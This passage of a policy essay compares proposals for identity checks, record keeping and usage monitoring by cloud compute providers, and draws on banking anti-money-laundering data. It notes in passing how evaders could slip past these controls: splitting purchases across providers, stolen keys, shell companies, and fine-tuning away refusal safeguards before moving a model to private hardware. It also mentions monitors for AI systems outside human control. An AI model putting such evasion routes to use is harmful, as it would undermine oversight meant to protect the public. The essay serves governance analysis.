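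Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log how much compute each customer used, which helps investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they confirm customers' identities and the broad type of work they run. As enforcers, they restrict customers who break the rules. Airlines do something similar when they keep passenger records, check passports and refuse boarding.

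Reporting to the government is a separate duty in this design. The provider would often keep its records to itself until it found a violation or received a warrant. Only some activities, such as a very large training run, might require a report in advance.

Goemans and colleagues would let a provider inspect logs if signs of dangerous content coincided with a jump in use and no verified purpose explained them.

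Requiring two signals reduces false alarms but also misses more abuse. If the classifier catches 90% of dangerous customers and the usage alarm catches half, and the two work independently, only 45% of dangerous customers trigger both. The rule would also miss anyone who needs only one short dangerous answer.

### Four customers

The designs differ most clearly when applied to particular customers. The last customer in the table uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

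| Customer | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | Goemans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firm with a sudden, legitimate surge | Provider compares the surge with the stated project, if the firm is near the threshold | Provider records the surge and can check the broad type of work | No inspection without a content signal |
| Thief with a verified firm's key | Provider sees the victim's name, and the use is usually far below the threshold | Records help investigators later, and the provider can cut off access | Inspection if both signals appear and the firm's purpose does not cover the use |
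| Buyer spread over several providers | Each provider sees a share of the total | Each provider keeps separate records | A provider may see a content signal but no jump in use |
| User of an open-weight model on private hardware | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

For the growing firm, the main benefit of an earlier identity check is that the provider knows whom to call. Egan and Heim list a purchase that exceeds the expected size of a project as a reason to reassess a customer. If the firm's use surged because it just launched a product, a short conversation can establish that. A provider with only the usage record would have to choose between ignoring the surge and restricting a customer it knew little about.

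The thief is harder to deal with, because the provider has verified the wrong person. The thefts in the published cases were also small compared with a training threshold. Even a $1 million theft is 2% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

Checking an account's purpose can help a provider detect a stolen key, depending on whose key it is. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to search for weaknesses in other companies' software. If the key belongs to a tyre shop, the requests do not fit the shop's business, and the provider can inspect them. If it belongs to a security firm, the same requests look like the firm's normal work, and the exemption for verified users protects the thief. The exemption would be safer if it applied only to named projects, known machines and an agreed amount of use, so that a key used from any other machine would lose it.

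A buyer who spreads purchases over several providers can stay below both Egan and Heim's threshold and the BIS threshold at each one. In an earlier survey of hardware controls, Ansari writes that identity checks are straightforward for a single provider and that the difficulty is coordination between providers.

Cloud providers cannot monitor people who use their own hardware. Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme should include companies that sell hardware or run large clusters for their own use, while Heim and colleagues would include large internal clusters. Including such clusters could cover a technology company with its own data centre, but would be unlikely to cover a person with one server in an office.

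### Finding one buyer at several providers

Providers could find a buyer who splits its computing among them by comparing their customer lists, but competitors who share such information may break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim think the government could solve this with guidance or legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already said that companies may share information about cyber threats, and that a well-designed scheme for doing so is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

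Two cloud providers can use a method called private set intersection to learn which names appear on both of their customer lists without revealing the others. The method finds only matching entries, so it would miss a buyer who registers a different shell company with each provider, unless the lists also included the companies' real owners.

Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their owners, which began in January 2024, would help with shell companies. But an interim rule in March 2025 exempted about 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to the Government Accountability Office. Cloud providers therefore have to rely more on documents from customers and on other registers.

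Banks have worked on the same problem for much longer. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, runs two information-sharing programmes. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes both.

In one programme, banks and other financial institutions may share suspicions directly with one another. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 1.4% of the year's suspicious-activity reports mentioned such sharing. In the other, an investigator sends the names of suspects to FinCEN, which asks financial institutions whether they have matching accounts or transactions. In 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 of these requests, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject.

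The second programme may be the better model for compute. A government that already suspected a buyer could ask every large provider about that buyer, and the providers would not have to exchange their full customer lists. But this would not reveal a buyer nobody already suspected.

Infrastructure providers could also share data outside the industry. Bollinger and colleagues want them to share it with independent monitors who look for AI systems outside human control. Ansari suggests that such schemes learn from aviation, where investigators are independent of airlines and regulators, and incident reporting is separate from decisions about liability. A cloud provider may be more willing to report that an alarm failed if the report does not become evidence in a lawsuit.

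### What do bank reports achieve?

US banks must verify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity. These rules are the closest large-scale precedent for the compute proposals, and the evidence on their value is mixed.

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything.

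Criminal investigators at the US tax authority searched these reports in 94% of their cases, according to the IRS (2026), and almost 89% of their investigations had a report on the main suspect. Their chief, Guy Ficco, described the data as "often the first signal that something isn't right", but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report, so the reports mostly helped with cases that had started some other way.

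Critics say the reports lead to very few investigations. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) compares the total number of reports of all kinds with the number of tax investigations they started. The figure of 275 is an estimate. The IRS had not yet published its total for 2025, so Anthony assumed 2,631 investigations, based on earlier years. The estimate matches the share that began with a suspicious-activity report, and counting every kind of report would raise it to about 308.

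Both numbers are small compared with 28.7 million, but each covers only one agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to bank reports in the same year, and FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because a report that starts no investigation may still describe a real crime, and investigators may need it years later. GAO (2024) found that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts work.

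Penalties affect the number of reports too. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the US reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reporting. FinCEN has since warned institutions against flooding the system with low-value reports, according to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*. A cloud provider that faced fines for missing a dangerous customer, but not for reporting a harmless one, would have the same reason to report too much.

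The bank figures are a reason to keep good records rather than send a report for every unusual event. If most investigations start from something other than these reports, the records are most useful when an investigator already has a name. Anthony concludes that banks should keep the information until an investigator obtains a warrant. Heim and colleagues' design already works this way for much of what a compute provider would record. This approach would help less against abuse that nobody had noticed, which automatic reports are supposed to catch.

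### Why training rules fit inference badly

A rule for AI training can focus on a few customers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below their compute threshold or well above it, because training a leading model takes far more compute than ordinary AI work. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows the customer before the work begins.

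Inference has no such gap. The highly active agent from the earlier estimate generates 5 million tokens a day. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, that takes about 10¹⁸ operations a day, so the agent would need about 27,000 years to reach 10²⁵. To catch it within a month, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which the ordinary company with eight H100s would cross in less than three hours.

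Identity checks also become less informative for inference. Ansari points out that checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas programs automatically generate huge numbers of inference requests. A provider can verify an account once and attach the result to every request, but this doesn't reveal what each request is for.

Learning the purpose usually means reading the text. Ansari considers the legal position closer to that of communications surveillance than to that of financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow monitoring in enough detail. The request may also come from one country, go to a company based in a second and run in a data centre in a third, so it may be unclear whose law applies.

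Even a simple duty to filter dangerous content would mean different things at different companies. AWS sells a filter that customers configure themselves, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a separate moderation service that customers can use, and Google lets customers adjust the filtering of four types of harm. A rule like the one Goemans and colleagues suggest would need a common definition of a content signal. Without one, the same request could justify an inspection at one provider but not at another.

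### Special terms for the most capable models

A provider can avoid having to choose a compute threshold by basing its checks on what a model can do. For instance, a customer who wants a model that is unusually good at hacking could face stricter checks even if they planned to send only ten requests. Verified access applies this idea by reserving some abilities for customers who have passed an additional check.

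The large vendors have parts of such a system. Ansari rates access control for individual customers as ready for use and finds it at all the vendors studied in detail. Anthropic may collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. Google's addendum for advanced models requires logging prompts and answers and sets out procedures for giving and withdrawing consent. The addendum covers Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and newer Claude Opus models in "dual-use contexts", where the same ability can help both defenders and attackers.

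Agreeing to extra monitoring gives a provider less assurance than proving a legitimate purpose, because a criminal can accept the terms and hope that the logs attract no attention. To apply Goemans and colleagues' exemption, a provider would need to know more, such as whose software a security firm has permission to test.

Identity checks would suit inference better than a training threshold does, because the provider performs them once per customer and doesn't need to estimate future use. But they could make verified accounts more attractive to steal, and the provider would still need to monitor them. A customer who failed the check could also turn to an open-weight model with similar abilities, if one existed.

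### Which adversaries can these controls stop?

Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference against four kinds of adversary, each with low, medium or high capability. The four are the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who runs it for others; the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further; and the user, who sends requests. For each combination, Ansari judged whether the mechanism was adequate, partly effective, inadequate or irrelevant.

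| Adversary | Mechanisms Ansari rates adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low-capability user | 13 |
| Medium-capability user | 6 |
| High-capability user | 3 |
| High-capability deployer, such as a state | 0 |

Against the state-level deployer, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three are partly effective. A state can run a model in its own data centre, where commercial providers' token counts, identity checks and filters don't apply. Two of the partly effective mechanisms rely on cryptography: secure hardware that proves which model is running, and digital signatures on an agent's actions. A state might still compromise the cryptographic keys that both use.

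The third is rate limiting. Ansari's reason is that even a state would have to use a commercial platform, and so face its quotas, to operate at commercial scale. This seems to overestimate how much states depend on commercial platforms, because a state with enough chips may not need one.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards that training has built into it, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the altered model runs on a cloud platform, the platform can still apply a separate content filter, limit the account's use or suspend the account. The platform loses these controls when the fine-tuner moves the model to private hardware.

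The ratings are judgements, not results of attacks on real systems. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use and agreed with Ansari on five, but this is a limited check on a different set of ratings. Ansari also rates each mechanism separately, so the table does not measure how well an identity check and a usage alarm work together. Combining them could improve the results against users, who have to go through a provider, but would do little against a state that never opens an account.

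Ansari considers seven mechanisms central to ordinary domestic regulation: token accounting, account identity, access control for each deployment, content filters, limits on where inference runs, rate limits, and the power to shut off a customer. Major vendors already offer all seven in some form, so a government could require them fairly soon. These mechanisms would mostly restrain customers and companies that operate openly within its territory.

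### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring inference. Prompts can contain medical questions, legal problems or unpublished work, and a government could misuse a system built to search them. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only customers' identities and chip-hours, so the provider would not read their data. Heim and colleagues add that the large customers they have in mind are companies, whose information European privacy law protects less than that of individuals.

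This reply holds for most of the information about a company's use of chips. It is weaker for identity checks, since the information Egan and Heim suggest collecting includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of owners and key staff. It does not apply to individuals who send prompts to a hosted model. Goemans and colleagues cite an objection that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with privacy rules, and they would allow inspection only where a provider could do it while protecting privacy.

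Companies want to protect their business secrets and might leave a provider that insisted on seeing their data. Heim and colleagues would rely mainly on billing and hardware records. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove specific facts, such as which safety tests it ran, without revealing anything else.

These duties can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the US in 2022, and Anthony cites $59 billion a year. The higher figure is about $2,000 for every report filed, although the money also pays for identity checks and monitoring. Egan and Heim answer that their threshold would affect only a handful of customers, who already give much of the same information to their banks. That answer would not apply to a rule for every inference account, because the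 rule would affect many more customers.

Smaller cloud companies may find compliance harder than Microsoft or Amazon would, which could drive them out of the market. This matters less under a training threshold, because the providers with enough chips to reach it tend to be large. Inference needs far fewer chips, so a rule that covered it would apply to many small companies. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for everyone who rents compute and detailed ones only for the largest users. That would limit the burden, but the light checks would reveal little about a small customer with a dangerous purpose.

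Egan and Heim accept that strict rules in the US alone could make its providers less attractive and push customers who value privacy towards places with weaker rules. They want the US to negotiate common standards with other countries and, if necessary, threaten to withhold chips. Banking has had an international body for setting common standards, the Financial Action Task Force, since 1989, and the network through which national financial-intelligence agencies exchange information now has 182 members.

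Ansari considers this kind of cooperation essential to the banking rules, which took about 30 years to spread across more than 200 jurisdictions. Compute rules would need similar cooperation, and inference is easier to move abroad than training. A company that takes a large training run abroad still needs thousands of chips in a country willing to host them. Someone who only wants to run an open-weight model may need a single server, and can rent it wherever the checks are weakest.
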